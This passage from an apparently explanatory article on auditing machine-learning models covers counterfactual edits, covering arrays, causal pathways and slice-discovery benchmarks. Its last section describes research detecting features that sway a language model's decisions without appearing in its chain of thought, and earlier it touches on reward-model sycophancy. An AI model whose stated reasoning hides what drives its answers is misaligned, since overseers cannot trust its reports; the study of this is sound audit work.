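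The workers strengthened another known bias. Models tend to predict entailment when almost all the words of the second sentence appear in the first, and the edited data contained an even larger share of entailments among such pairs. It is harder to tell whether this harmed the models, because on a test built to expose the bias they scored below 10% with or without the edits, which left little room to get worse.

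Another drawback of minimal edits is that people usually change words but not sentence structure. Fan and colleagues examined the errors of a model trained on edited film reviews and found that it struggled with complicated sentences. For example, one reviewer called a film predictable but praised its style and depth. A model trained on unedited reviews correctly classed this review as positive, while the model trained on edits narrowly classed it as negative. The researchers picked five such cases by hand, so the cases illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is.

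In a hospital, the editor might be a program that adds synthetic disease to X-rays. If it always drew the same texture, a classifier could learn the texture instead of the disease. Radiologists who vet the images one at a time might approve them all without noticing the shared texture.

### Machine-written edits and newer models

Early programs for editing training data often made models less accurate. Fan and colleagues trained RoBERTa on film reviews and tested it on reviews from three other sources. Average accuracy on those sources was 90.3% with no edits and 91.6% with human edits, but only 83.8% with edits from a program that substituted words. The program's edits slightly raised accuracy on reviews from the original source, from 88.0% to 90.2%, so testing only on that source would not have revealed the problem. Their remedy treats the original and edited data as two separate environments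 and favours features that predict the label in both. It raised average accuracy on the other sources from 83.8% to 88.8%, still below the 90.3% with no edits.

Programs that produced more varied edits did better. Dixit and colleagues designed one in response to Joshi and He's findings. It searches a large collection of text for passages with the opposite meaning to an example, then gives words from them to GPT-3, a language model from 2020, which uses them to rewrite the example. On one outside set of film reviews, accuracy was 84.6% after training without edits, 88.2% with human edits and 90.8% with the program's edits. But on test reviews that people had edited, human edits were the best training data, with 88.5% accuracy against 86.4% for the program's. The edit-type experiments give reason to expect this, since people made both the training and test edits.

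Software can write far more edits than people can, and it also reduces the need for human labels, but people still choose what kinds of edit it makes. Balashankar, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals*, had software generate edits on which the classifier was uncertain and used a second classifier to label most of them. They report that human labels for a tenth of the edits gave gains similar to those from labelling them all. But their generator used a fixed list of eight edit types, six of which were the ones Joshi and He had studied. Later systems have kept similar restrictions. *SALAD* (2025) uses a language model to write the edits but tells it which parts of speech to change, and for natural language inference it only turns entailments into contradictions or contradictions into entailments.

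The closest recent test of the theory involves reward models, which score a language model's answers to guide its training. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) asked a language model to list the attributes that make an answer good, such as factual accuracy, and then to rewrite answers to make one attribute better or worse. They also matched existing answers with unrelated questions and labelled the answers as tied, to teach the reward model that surface differences alone should not earn a higher score. Although nobody had listed any spurious features, and the best-performing model had not trained on the changes used to test it, that model beat the baselines on 21 of 23 changes that should not affect an answer's score, such as paraphrases and irrelevant additions.

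This is good evidence that experts need not name every shortcut. It is weaker evidence about the risk of omitting robust features, because all 23 tests concern changes that a reward model should ignore. A test of that risk would change a real aspect of quality that was missing from the language model's list. Accuracy on a broader benchmark mostly rose, which is evidence against serious harm, though it fell by 0.3 to 1.5 points on ordinary chat in all six comparisons with a model trained without edits. The training data also still included the original examples, which should protect unedited features as dilution did for Joshi and He. Every version trained with some kind of tie outperformed the version trained without ties, so the edits were not enough by themselves.

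Even edits to a correctly named feature can overshoot. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports training reward models on edited answers to reduce five biases: preferences for length, jargon, vagueness, sycophancy and structured formatting. All five preferences weakened, which brought the models closer to human judgements on the first three. Disagreement with people rose on the other two, from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy and from 12.6% to 17.3% for structured formatting, because the models had not favoured these features more than people did before the training.

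Tests on current language models seldom check features outside the training edits. Demir and colleagues trained a small model released in 2025 on some of their race and gender prompt pairs, then tested it only on benchmarks for the same categories. They did find that one method, which made the model's word-by-word predictions similar for both prompts in a pair, failed to transfer fully between formats. It did well on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions but much less well on open-ended requests, where the two responses began alike and then diverged.

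*Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) describes correcting a language model's written reasoning where it broke an instruction, then training the model on the corrections. With one version of the method, the model improved mainly on the kinds of instruction that appeared in training. On other kinds, accuracy fell slightly, by an amount that could easily be chance. The edits were to the model's reasoning rather than its inputs, so the comparison is loose. More encouragingly, *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) reports that training on machine-written edits in several languages generally improved accuracy on human-written edits in a topic-classification task.

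Nobody appears to have repeated Joshi and He's edit-type experiment with a current language model, so it is unclear whether the outright harm persists. More recent results suggest that the benefits are often limited to the edited features and similar ones, and that serious harm is less likely when the edits are varied and the training data still includes ordinary examples. A team can check its own case with fairly little effort by leaving one type of edit out of training and then testing the model on that type. If the model is less accurate on it than a model trained without edits, the edits may also reduce accuracy on features the team never thought of.

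## Testing combinations of features and causal pathways

Even if every feature is listed, an audit that changes one feature at a time can miss interactions. For example, the pneumonia classifier might make an error only when the scanner is portable and the hospital's marker is present. Starting from varied images helps, because if an image already shows the marker, changing the scanner type to portable is enough to expose the error, but the auditors may not have such images.

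### Covering many combinations with few tests

If an image has ten two-valued features, there are only 10 ways to change a single feature. But the features form 45 pairs with four settings each (both present, both absent, or either one present alone), for a total of 180. The 120 triples have eight settings each, for a total of 960, and all ten features together have 1,024 combinations.

Auditors do not need 180 tests to try all the pair settings, because every image has some value for all ten features and so contains 45 pair settings at once. A *covering array* is a set of tests chosen so that every setting of every pair, or of every triple, occurs at least once. *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (2026) gives an array that covers all pairs of ten features in six tests, the fewest possible. Here 1 means that the feature is present:

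| Test | Marker | Portable | Bright | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Test 1 includes every feature. Each feature is also in two of the other five tests, and no two features are in the same two. So for any two features, at least one test has the first without the second, at least one has the second without the first, and at least one has neither.

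The number of tests needed grows slowly as features are added. *Determining Covering Array Numbers via Balanced Covering Arrays* (2025) reports that the minimum number of tests that covers every pair of settings is known for any number of two-valued features. By the formula, ten tests are enough for 126 features. Covering triples takes more tests. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), shows an array that covers all 960 triple settings of ten two-valued features in 13 tests.

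The example model fails tests 1 and 6, so the six tests show that there is a fault but not which features cause it. No single feature can be the cause, because each is present in at least one test that the model passes. But each of the six pairs among the first four features occurs in tests 1 and 6 and no others, so all six explain the results equally well. If one pair is responsible, at most three more tests are needed to find it. *Constrained Detecting Arrays* (2021) describes larger designs that can locate a limited number of faulty combinations from the results alone.

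The six tests can also miss a fault that depends on three features, because six tests cannot cover all eight combinations of any three features. In this array, the marker and the portable scanner appear together only in bright images. A model that fails only when both are present and the image has normal brightness would pass every test.

Auditors must apply each row's combination of edits to many images, because a classifier's errors vary from patient to patient. Applying six rows to 100 X-rays produces 600 edited images, compared with 102,400 for all combinations. Someone must still determine the right answer for each edited image, a difficulty software testers call the oracle problem. In counterfactual oversight, this usually takes an expert's time.

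### How many conditions trigger a software failure

Software testers justify small arrays with evidence that most failures need only a few conditions. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, analysed 329 error reports from a NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies. The 2010 guide reports figures for six kinds of software. The table shows the percentage of failures that testers could trigger by setting at most the given number of variables:

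| Kind of software | 1 variable | 2 variables | 3 variables | 4 variables | 5 variables | 6 variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | | |
| Web browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Web server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| NASA database | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | | |
| Network security | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | not reported | 53 | 74 | 89 | 100 | |

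Testing all pairs would therefore have caught 53% to 97% of these failures, and no failure needed more than six variables. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a web page last updated in 2024, still gives six as the usual limit but adds that testing up to that limit cannot guarantee finding every defect.

These figures probably make failures look simpler than they are. They include only failures that somebody found, and a failure that needs five conditions at once is harder to find than one that needs a single condition. The medical figures come from 109 of 342 recalls, because the other records lacked the detail needed to count the conditions. In the collision-avoidance study, researchers planted the errors.

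### Whether the software figures carry over

One explanation from Kuhn, Kacker and Lei is that programs rarely test many variables at the same point. Of 7,685 conditions that control what aircraft software does next, 74% involved one variable and 94% involved at most two. Each output of a neural network instead combines many parts of the input, so there is little reason to assume that its failures follow the same pattern.

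Results so far differ between a model's average accuracy and its behaviour on particular inputs. Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026), in *TestifAI*, studied average accuracy on four image tasks and one language task. For each task they chose three kinds of edit, such as blur, brightness and zoom, each with a severity from 0 to 5, which gives 216 settings. They measured accuracy on the 91 settings with at most two edits, then trained a statistical model to predict accuracy on the 125 that combine all three.

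If the edits act independently, the predicted accuracy under all of them is the product of the accuracies under each one, so 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 give 0.504. The statistical model also learns from pairs of edits that depart from this rule. The team reports an error below 7% for accuracy averaged over groups of settings, but the error reached about 11 percentage points in a group where all three edits were fairly severe. They warn that the method can go wrong when three edits together have an effect that doesn't appear with any pair, and suggest measuring a few triples as a check.

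Pairs were much less informative about individual inputs in *M³-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026). *M³-Test* gave four fairly small models 1,500 questions about images, with five kinds of edit to the image and five to the wording, each at four strengths, so every question had 40 single edits and 400 combinations of one image edit with one text edit. One model correctly answered a question about a colour when the image was slightly blurred, and again when a few letters in the question were changed to resemble scanning errors. With both changes, it answered "Brown" instead of "Black".

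The two Qwen models failed under at least one combination of edits on 26% to 29% of the questions they had answered correctly both unedited and under all 40 single edits. They failed fewer than 0.6% of the individual tests of combined edits, so an average would have made them look almost perfect. Chance and marking errors explain only a small part of these failures. When Wan and Wang reran the failures, about 90% recurred, and their manual review of 71 failures supported 57.

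They also compared ways to choose 25 combinations per question. The table gives the percentage of the vulnerable questions that each method found for the two Qwen models:

| How the 25 tests were chosen | Vulnerable questions found |
|---|---|
| At random | 43–44% |
| Covering arrays for pairs | 53–57% |
| Strongest edits first | 65–68% |
| Combinations that had often broken other models | about 80% |

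The arrays covered all pairs among four factors (the kind and strength of the image edit and of the text edit), yet they missed over two-fifths of the vulnerable questions. Many failures depended on a particular combination of all four factors. The software figures therefore do not justify treating a model as safe once it passes a pairwise test. Records of earlier models' failures helped more, much as records of past outcomes helped forecast misalignment. But testing an earlier model on every combination takes many tests, so this approach suits developers who replace their models often.

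Some combinations of features cause a failure even though their effects on the model's score simply add up. Suppose a classifier reports pneumonia when its score reaches 0.50, a healthy patient's image scores 0.30, and the marker and the portable scanner add 0.15 each. The image passes with either edit alone, at 0.45, but fails with both, at 0.60. Auditors who recorded the scores could have predicted this from the single edits. If the two features affect the score only when both are present, each single edit leaves it at 0.30, and auditors can't predict the failure from those results. Recording scores as well as pass or fail therefore helps auditors catch the first kind of failure with little extra work.

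Other researchers measure the coverage of a dataset instead of a set of edits. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) describes measuring the share of possible feature combinations that occur in a dataset. For example, a hospital's test images may or may not contain a marker, and may or may not come from a portable scanner. If the images include every combination except a portable scanner without the marker, coverage is three out of four. Auditors can calculate this before making any edits if someone has recorded the features.

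*Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) cites a finding that models perform better when trained on datasets with greater coverage, but coverage alone does not show that a model handles the covered cases correctly. Programs that search existing data for combinations on which a model fails need enough examples of each combination. The program in *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) skips any combination with fewer than ten examples, so it can miss the rare cases that an edit could create.

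Some researchers instead count combinations of neuron activity inside the network. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, describes a tool that generates inputs until it has covered the targeted combinations. Such coverage is hard to relate to an expert's list of features, and Wan and Wang cite evidence that increasing neuron coverage does not always uncover more defects.

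### What to change and what to hold fixed

Features can also affect each other. Suppose hospital staff usually X-ray patients lying down when they use a portable scanner and standing up when they use a fixed one. An expert who edits an image to look as if it came from a portable scanner must decide whether to change the patient's position too.

The *total effect* of a feature is the change in an outcome when the feature changes and everything it causes changes with it. A *path-specific effect* is the part of that change that passes through chosen causal pathways, while features on the other pathways keep the values they would have had without the change. A *mediator* is a feature in the middle of a pathway, such as position here.

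Take a model with this score:

score = 0.20 + 0.05 × portable + 0.20 × lying down

Each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent. Staff have 10% of patients lie down for the fixed scanner and 90% for the portable one. The causal diagram has two pathways:

scanner → score

scanner → position → score

The effect along the first pathway, with position held fixed, is 0.05. The effect through position is 0.20 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.16. The total effect is 0.21.

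If the auditors tolerate a change in the average score of up to 0.10, leaving a mediator out of the causal diagram reverses their verdict. Experts who omit position edit only the look of the image, measure a change of 0.05 and pass the model. But when a hospital replaces its fixed scanners with portable ones, the average score rises by 0.21, which is above the limit.

A missing confounder (a common cause of two features) can reverse the verdict in the other direction. Suppose the scanner has no influence on position. All severely ill patients lie down and nobody else does. Staff tend to choose the portable scanner for severely ill patients, who make up 90% of portable images and 10% of fixed ones, so the records again show 90% and 10% of patients lying down. Experts who leave severity out of the diagram conclude that the scanner changes the position, edit both features and report an effect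 of 0.21. But if the hospital switched scanners and treated the same patients, the score would change by only 0.05.

The records of scanner and position fit both diagrams, so more records of the same kind would not show which is correct. The technicians might know whether they ask patients to lie down because of the machine, though experts can disagree about such arrows. The model relies on position in either case, and an edit to position alone would reveal this. Which diagram is correct determines whether the scanner causes the problem and what will happen if the hospital replaces it.

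Suppose the two features also interact, so that the score rises by a further 0.10 when an image is both portable and taken lying down. Changing the scanner alone, with positions as they were for the fixed scanner, now raises the average score by 0.06. Changing the positions alone, with the fixed scanner, raises it by 0.16. Changing both raises it by 0.30, which is 0.08 more than the sum of the separate changes. Testing each pathway separately can therefore miss part of the harm, just as testing each feature separately can.

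Auditors need the total effect to predict what will happen when a hospital changes something, and a path-specific effect to tell whether the model uses a route that experts consider illegitimate. For example, a patient's age might raise the score through visible lung disease, which is proper evidence, and lower it through the appearance of the bones, which is not. If the two effects were equal in size, the total effect would be zero and the model would appear to ignore age.

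### Edits that miss their target

Even with the right diagram, a generative model may change more of an image than the expert intended. If portable scanners and markers usually occur together in its training images, it might add a marker whenever someone asks for a portable scanner. In the interaction example, the auditors would then see the audited model fail after what they believed was a single edit, and would wrongly blame the scanner alone.

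As a control, auditors can have the generator recreate the image without changing the selected feature. If the score still changes, the generator itself causes at least part of the score change seen after an edit. Auditors can also check whether an edit altered other features on their list, such as the marker, but this check won't catch changes to features that nobody thought to list.

Combining edits makes them harder to validate. Some of Arif and colleagues' combined edits left images that people could not identify, and a model's failure on such an image is weak evidence about its safety. Automatic measures of image quality did not fully solve this, since they sometimes gave identifiable and unidentifiable images the same score. Auditors may also want to exclude combinations that cannot occur, but some are impossible only under current practice. For example, a hospital may have no images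 of healthy people from portable scanners until it starts using them for screening.

Other edits leave the input unchanged, as the random typing errors in Wan and Wang's study sometimes did with short questions. When they checked for duplicates, they found that only 384,069 of each model's 661,500 nominal inputs, including the unedited ones, were different. An auditor who counted every planned edit as a test would have overstated the number of different inputs by about 70%.

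## Searching the data for groups where a model fails

Auditors who cannot list every feature can look for what the model's mistakes have in common. A *slice* is a subset of the data whose members share a describable property, such as X-rays of healthy patients taken with a portable scanner. *Slice discovery* is an automated search for slices on which a model does unusually badly. It needs only labelled examples and the model's predictions for them, so nobody has to name a feature in advance.

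High average accuracy can completely hide such a slice. Only 1.2% of Zech and colleagues' NIH X-rays were positive for pneumonia, so a model that called every NIH patient healthy would be right 98.8% of the time.

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes models trained to detect collapsed lungs that have learned to look for chest drains, which doctors insert to treat the condition. These models often miss collapsed lungs in patients without drains, many of whom have presumably not been treated yet. Hospital records may not include whether an image shows a drain, in which case nobody can calculate a model's accuracy for this group from the records alone.

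### How Domino finds a slice

Domino works in three steps.

1. It turns each example into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that similar examples get similar numbers. For photographs it uses CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, which puts images and text in the same space.
2. It sorts the examples into clusters by their content, correct label and predicted label together.
3. It describes each cluster. It averages the embeddings in the cluster, subtracts the average for the cluster's most common class, and picks the phrase that best fits the difference from a list of thousands. Without the subtraction, the phrase for a cluster of pneumonia images might just be "pneumonia".

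The second step assumes that every example belongs to one of several hidden slices. Each slice j has a size p, a typical range of embeddings z, and typical proportions of correct labels y and predictions ŷ. An example's score for slice j is

p(j) × P(z | j) × P(y | j)^γ × P(ŷ | j)^γ.

For each example, the program adds up the scores over all slices and takes the logarithm. It adjusts the slices to make the sum of these logarithms as high as possible, then reports the slices where labels and predictions differ most.

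The exponent γ sets how much errors count relative to content. If γ is zero, the program groups images purely by content. If γ is very large, it only separates false alarms from missed cases. Suppose the model predicts pneumonia for 90% of slice A and 10% of slice B, and also for an image that otherwise fits both slices equally well. That image is 9 times as likely to belong to A as to B when γ is 1, and about 3.5 billion times as likely when γ is 10, the default. The exponent probably has to be this large because an embedding contains hundreds of numbers, which would otherwise outweigh the label and the prediction.

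Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings, each with a known slice on which the model did badly, using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Domino found 36% of these slices, while earlier methods found at most 23%. For photographs, the phrase Domino ranked first as a description of the slice was its name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of settings, depending on the type of slice.

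There were three types of slice. A rare slice has few training examples, a noisy-label slice has many wrong labels, and a correlation slice arises when another feature predicts the answer in the training data. Correlation slices are the closest to shortcuts, and on these, simply sorting examples by correct and predicted label beat Domino's clustering for photographs. This may be because a model with a strong shortcut makes most of its errors where the shortcut predicts the wrong label, so the group of false positives is already the slice.

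### Searching by tags or concepts

HiBug2, Chen and colleagues' program for finding failing combinations in existing data, describes the images first and then looks for failures, the reverse of Domino's order. A GPT model compares pairs of images and proposes attributes of the main object, the background and the whole image, such as colour, clutter and sharpness. It then lists possible values for each attribute and tags every image. The program calculates the tested model's performance on each combination of tags, and drops a combination if the tested model does better on it than on the broader group it belongs to.

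Every slice therefore comes with a description, but there can be a great many slices. For a classifier of five kinds of bear, HiBug2 found 1,086 combinations of three tags on which accuracy was more than 20 points below average. One was white teddy bears not holding anything, which the classifier tended to confuse with polar bears. Many of the combinations must overlap, and some are probably due to chance. The program accepts groups as small as ten images, and this classifier, which was 78% accurate, would get five or fewer right in about 5% of randomly chosen groups of ten.

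The team also used the slices to choose 500 extra training images, which raised the bear classifier's accuracy from 78.0% to 83.9%. Adding 500 randomly chosen images instead raised it to 81.7%, so most of the gain came from having more data.

A newer method, *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026), uses concept bottleneck models, which first predict whether named concepts are present in an image and then predict the answer from those concepts alone. For each misclassified image, CB-SLICE sets one concept at a time to present or absent and measures how much the model's answer changes. It keeps the concepts with the largest effects, clusters the misclassified images by the model's scores for those concepts, and reports which concepts contribute most to placing an image in each cluster.

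In one standard test, a model must tell landbirds from waterbirds. Most waterbirds in the training data appear against water, so the known failure is misclassifying landbirds on water. But the model got about 80% of those right. CB-SLICE found a group of misclassified landbirds that the model had wrongly scored as medium-sized. About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data were waterbirds, as were nearly all the medium-sized birds beside a lake. Size and background together explain the errors better than background alone, though the researchers judged this explanation by inspection and did not score it against a known answer.

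This approach is limited because somebody must supply the concepts. For the bird test, the researchers used 112 annotations of the birds' parts and added the background. If nobody had thought of the background, CB-SLICE could not have named it. HiBug2 has a milder version of this problem because it can only find slices that its tags describe.

### Benchmark results

Researchers usually score these methods by *precision at 10*. They match each known slice to the discovered slice that fits it best, take the ten most typical members of the discovered slice, and count how many belong to the known slice. Konforti and colleagues also report purity, the share of all members of the discovered slice that belong to the known slice. The table gives both as percentages, with precision first. GEORGE is an older method that clusters the model's internal activity.

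| Benchmark | GEORGE | Domino | HiBug2 | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds and waterbirds | 22 / 13 | 72 / 17 | 20 / 25 | 78 / 70 |
| Sex of people in photographs | 49 / 17 | 63 / 45 | 55 / 51 | 92 / 66 |
| Cats and dogs | 83 / 69 | 70 / 51 | 60 / 49 | 82 / 76 |
| Sum of two handwritten digits | 17 / 9 | 44 / 20 | 50 / 56 | 95 / 90 |

These figures are for concept bottleneck models trained in two stages. CB-SLICE clearly has the best results overall, and its slices are much purer than Domino's. However, each of the four benchmarks has only two known slices, so the table covers only eight in all. In every benchmark, the concepts given to CB-SLICE included the features that define those slices.

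*Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) used a larger benchmark with 886 settings. Its method links each example to its nearest neighbours in the embedding. It then looks for a group of limited size with high error and many links between its members, so that the group is likely to make sense to a person. The table gives precision at 10, in per cent.

| Type of slice | PlaneSpot | Spotlight | Domino | Manifold compactness |
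|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 26.1 | 32.3 | 36.2 | 47.4 |
| Rare | 18.1 | 28.7 | 52.5 | 61.1 |
| Noisy label | 29.4 | 43.2 | 51.7 | 60.6 |

The two best methods did worst on correlation slices, the type that matters most for shortcuts. This may be partly because the correlation slices used photographs of faces, while the other two types used photographs of many kinds of objects.

Benchmarks like these probably overstate how well the methods would do in a real audit. Their builders need to know the right answer, so they use slices that people have already named and annotated. Yu and colleagues object that such annotations may overlook other patterns of failure. A feature like "blond hair" is also easy to see and describe, which helps both the embedding and the phrase list. The hospital's marker, or a trace of how one scanner compresses its images, may be harder to see or describe.

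The scoring is also generous. Precision at 10 uses the known answer to pick the best-matching slice and ignores the rest. If a program reports 20 slices and one is real, the other 19 don't lower its score, but an auditor would have to investigate all 20. A high score also doesn't mean that the program found most of the failing examples, because only ten examples count.

The benchmarks can also be unfair to a method, because a trained model may have real faults that nobody annotated, and a method that finds those instead gets no credit. To reduce this problem, Eyuboglu and colleagues also ran tests with simulated predictions whose errors were random apart from the annotated faults.

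### What people make of the slices

Most slice discovery programs show a person a set of images, and the person has to work out what the images have in common. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether people do this correctly. They trained a model to detect objects in everyday photographs and chose five kinds of object: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each kind, they took four slices from Domino, four from PlaneSpot, and four sets of randomly chosen errors as a baseline, making 60 slices. Like Domino, PlaneSpot clusters examples by content and error, but it uses the model's internal activity and confidence instead of CLIP.

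The participants were 15 computer-science students with some knowledge of machine learning. Each saw 12 slices without knowing which method had produced them, and three students reviewed each slice. For every slice, they saw 20 photographs with the model's errors marked. They described a group on which they thought the model did badly, selected the photographs that fitted their description, and rated how hard the slice was to describe.

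This produced 180 hypotheses. To check them, the researchers used CLIP to rank photographs by similarity to each description, then looked through the top 80 and kept up to 40 that matched. They could not check 44 of the hypotheses because they found fewer than 15 matches for each. They counted each of the other 136 as correct if the model's accuracy on the matching photographs was at least 20 points lower than on 100 typical photographs of the same object.

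| Source of the 20 photographs | Correct hypotheses | Photographs that fitted the description |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. The standard errors were about seven to eight points, and the hypotheses were not fully independent, since 15 people wrote all of them. Still, Domino came first and random errors last at every threshold the researchers tried.

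The 73% figure may be too high, because the typical photographs were easier than average for four of the five objects. The model detected broccoli in 88% of the typical photographs but only 58% of all broccoli photographs, so a hypothesis could pass the test even if the model did better on that group than on broccoli photographs overall. Johnson and colleagues chose this comparison because CLIP tends to retrieve clear, easy photographs for any description. When they compared each group with all photographs of the object instead, fewer hypotheses were correct, but the ranking of the methods stayed the same.

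The most useful finding for auditors is that a description can fit most of the photographs in a slice and still be wrong. The number of photographs that fitted a description had almost no correlation (0.06) with whether it was correct. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs fitted, 60% of descriptions were correct, compared with 61% across all Domino and PlaneSpot slices.

This happens because these programs look for errors, so they may show an unrepresentative part of a group. Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of all X-rays, and also on 10% of the 1,000 taken with a portable scanner. A program can put 20 of the 100 errors on portable images in one slice. A radiologist who sees that slice might well conclude that the model does worse on portable images, when its error rate is the same on them as on other X-rays.

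People also disagreed about what they saw. All three viewers gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the Domino and PlaneSpot slices, and for 30% all three descriptions were different. In one case of agreement, all three wrote that the model missed broccoli on pizza. Recognizing a spurious feature is therefore harder than it may seem, because experts must first notice it among everything else that the images share. Auditors could also use the disagreement, since three different descriptions of a slice give them three hypotheses to test.

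Radiologists reading X-rays might do better than these students because they know what normal variation looks like, or worse if they concentrate on the anatomy and ignore the edges of the image. No later controlled study appears to have tested this, or whether the written descriptions from newer tools help people reach more accurate conclusions.

### Checking a description on fresh examples

Auditors should therefore treat every slice as a hypothesis. Once they have a description, they should collect new examples that fit it, whether or not the model gets them right, and compare the model's accuracy on these with its accuracy on other examples with the same label. Johnson and colleagues suggest looking especially for counter-evidence, meaning examples that fit the description but that the model gets right.

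The new examples should come from data that the program has not searched. Johnson and colleagues drew theirs from the same pool of photographs, so some may also have been in the slices, which would make the hypotheses look more accurate. The number of examples also matters. If a model is 70% accurate on a group, the margin of error with 40 examples is about 14 points either way. With 15 examples, the minimum in the study, it is about 23 points, which is larger than the gap the researchers were testing for.

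Finding examples that fit a description is often the hardest part. In *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024) examined 20 popular projects on a model evaluation platform and found that developers mostly defined slices of data by easily computed properties, such as text length. Keyword searches miss many examples that reading would find. In a set of hotel reviews, a search for the word "location" found about 6% of the reviews that discussed location. A longer list of keywords, written after inspecting many of the reviews, found 65%.

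Yang and colleagues' tool, SemSlicer, uses a language model to label whether each text fits the description. They tested it on 26 groups with known members and measured its accuracy by the F1 score, which is high only if the tool selects most of the right texts and few wrong ones. The best version, in which a person helped write the instructions, averaged 75.9%. On real online comments, the most realistic of the four datasets, it averaged only 59.2%. Current language models would probably do better, since the tool used models now several generations old.

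SemSlicer's selections were imperfect but still showed where a model was weak. The models under test did significantly worse on seven of the 26 groups, and SemSlicer identified all seven, with one false alarm. The researchers estimated that selecting a group from 6,000 comments cost $0.26 to $9.56, compared with $432 for human annotators. They also ran a case study with practitioners, but they had limited control over its setting, so it does not replace a controlled experiment.

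Checking on fresh examples also helps auditors rule out groups where the model did badly only by chance, which a search through thousands of combinations is likely to produce. If the model did badly by chance on a group of ten images, it will usually do about as well on another 40 from that group as it does on other images.

### What a search of the data can miss

Slice discovery can only find failures that occur in the evaluation data, so it is limited by that data's coverage and bias, as *GH-ESD* (2025) notes. A sample of 1,000 NIH X-rays would contain about 12 cases of pneumonia, too few for HiBug2 to divide into subgroups. A shortcut also stays hidden if it gives the right answer throughout the data. If the marker predicts pneumonia at every hospital that supplied images, relying on it causes few errors for a program to cluster.

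HiBug2 is designed to get around this by generating guesses about slices that the data lack. It replaces one tag in a known failure with a similar tag, or prompts GPT to suggest difficult combinations. The bear classifier performed 7.6% worse than usual on slices predicted with the first approach and 18.4% worse on those predicted with the second. The guesses still use the attributes already on the list, and conditions that appear in no data need other methods.

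The labels also have to be right, because the software counts every disagreement with a label as the model's error. When Yu and colleagues ran Domino on photographs of people labelled as not blond, the slice it found included women who were blond. Wrong labels can also hide a failure. If one hospital's records list pneumonia too often, a model that overdiagnoses pneumonia there will appear accurate.

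The search works only if the embedding represents the feature that causes the model's failures. An embedding trained on X-rays and their accompanying text is unlikely to record a marker that the text never mentions. If the audited model relies on the marker, its own internal activity should contain it. Eyuboglu and colleagues found some support for this. On photographs, searches using the model's own activity did nearly 15 points worse overall than searches using general-purpose embeddings, but the gap was much smaller on correlation slices. Auditors who suspect a shortcut could therefore run the search with both the model's activity and a general-purpose embedding.

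A model may fail on a real slice for reasons other than a shortcut. Yu and colleagues applied their method to a model that classed patients as ill or healthy from chest X-rays. Among healthy patients, the method found a slice with 63.3% accuracy, compared with 91.0% overall, and the images sampled from it all showed the patient from the left side. The model might be using the view as a shortcut, but the training data might also have included too few side views, or side views might be harder to read. In driving scenes, the same method found slices of pedestrians and traffic lights at night, where poor light is enough to explain the failures.

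Comparing models can help explain why they fail on a slice. HiBug2 found that the worst slices of four object-detection models overlapped by 86% on average, which suggests that those images are simply difficult. For three image classifiers the overlap was 31%, which points more towards what each model learned from its data. But models trained on similar data can share a shortcut, so high overlap doesn't prove that the images are difficult. To find out whether the model uses the view, auditors would need an edit that changes only the view.

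## Having software propose the features to test

Slice discovery can describe a group of failures, but someone still has to edit the suspected feature to find out whether it causes them. In newer programs, a language model suggests features that might influence the model under test, and software then writes the edits and compares the results. Experts no longer have to think of every feature, but they still have to judge which of the influential features are spurious.

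### Suggesting concepts from 30 examples

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that tests language models on yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. The program looks for features that change a model's decision without appearing as a reason in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer.

1. The program sorts the task's inputs into ten clusters of similar texts and takes three from each.
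2. A language model reads these 30 inputs and lists concepts that might influence the decision, such as the applicant's gender. It does not see the tested model's answers.
3. A second language model writes two versions of each input, one that shows the concept and one that removes or reverses it.
4. A third language model rates up to 100 of these pairs for each concept. If more than a quarter of them differ in other ways that could matter, the program drops the concept.
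5. The tested model judges both versions, and a statistical test checks whether its decisions flip more often in one direction than in the other.
6. The program also drops any concept that the tested model gives as a reason in more than 30% of its ordinary responses, or in more than 30% of the cases where its decision flipped.

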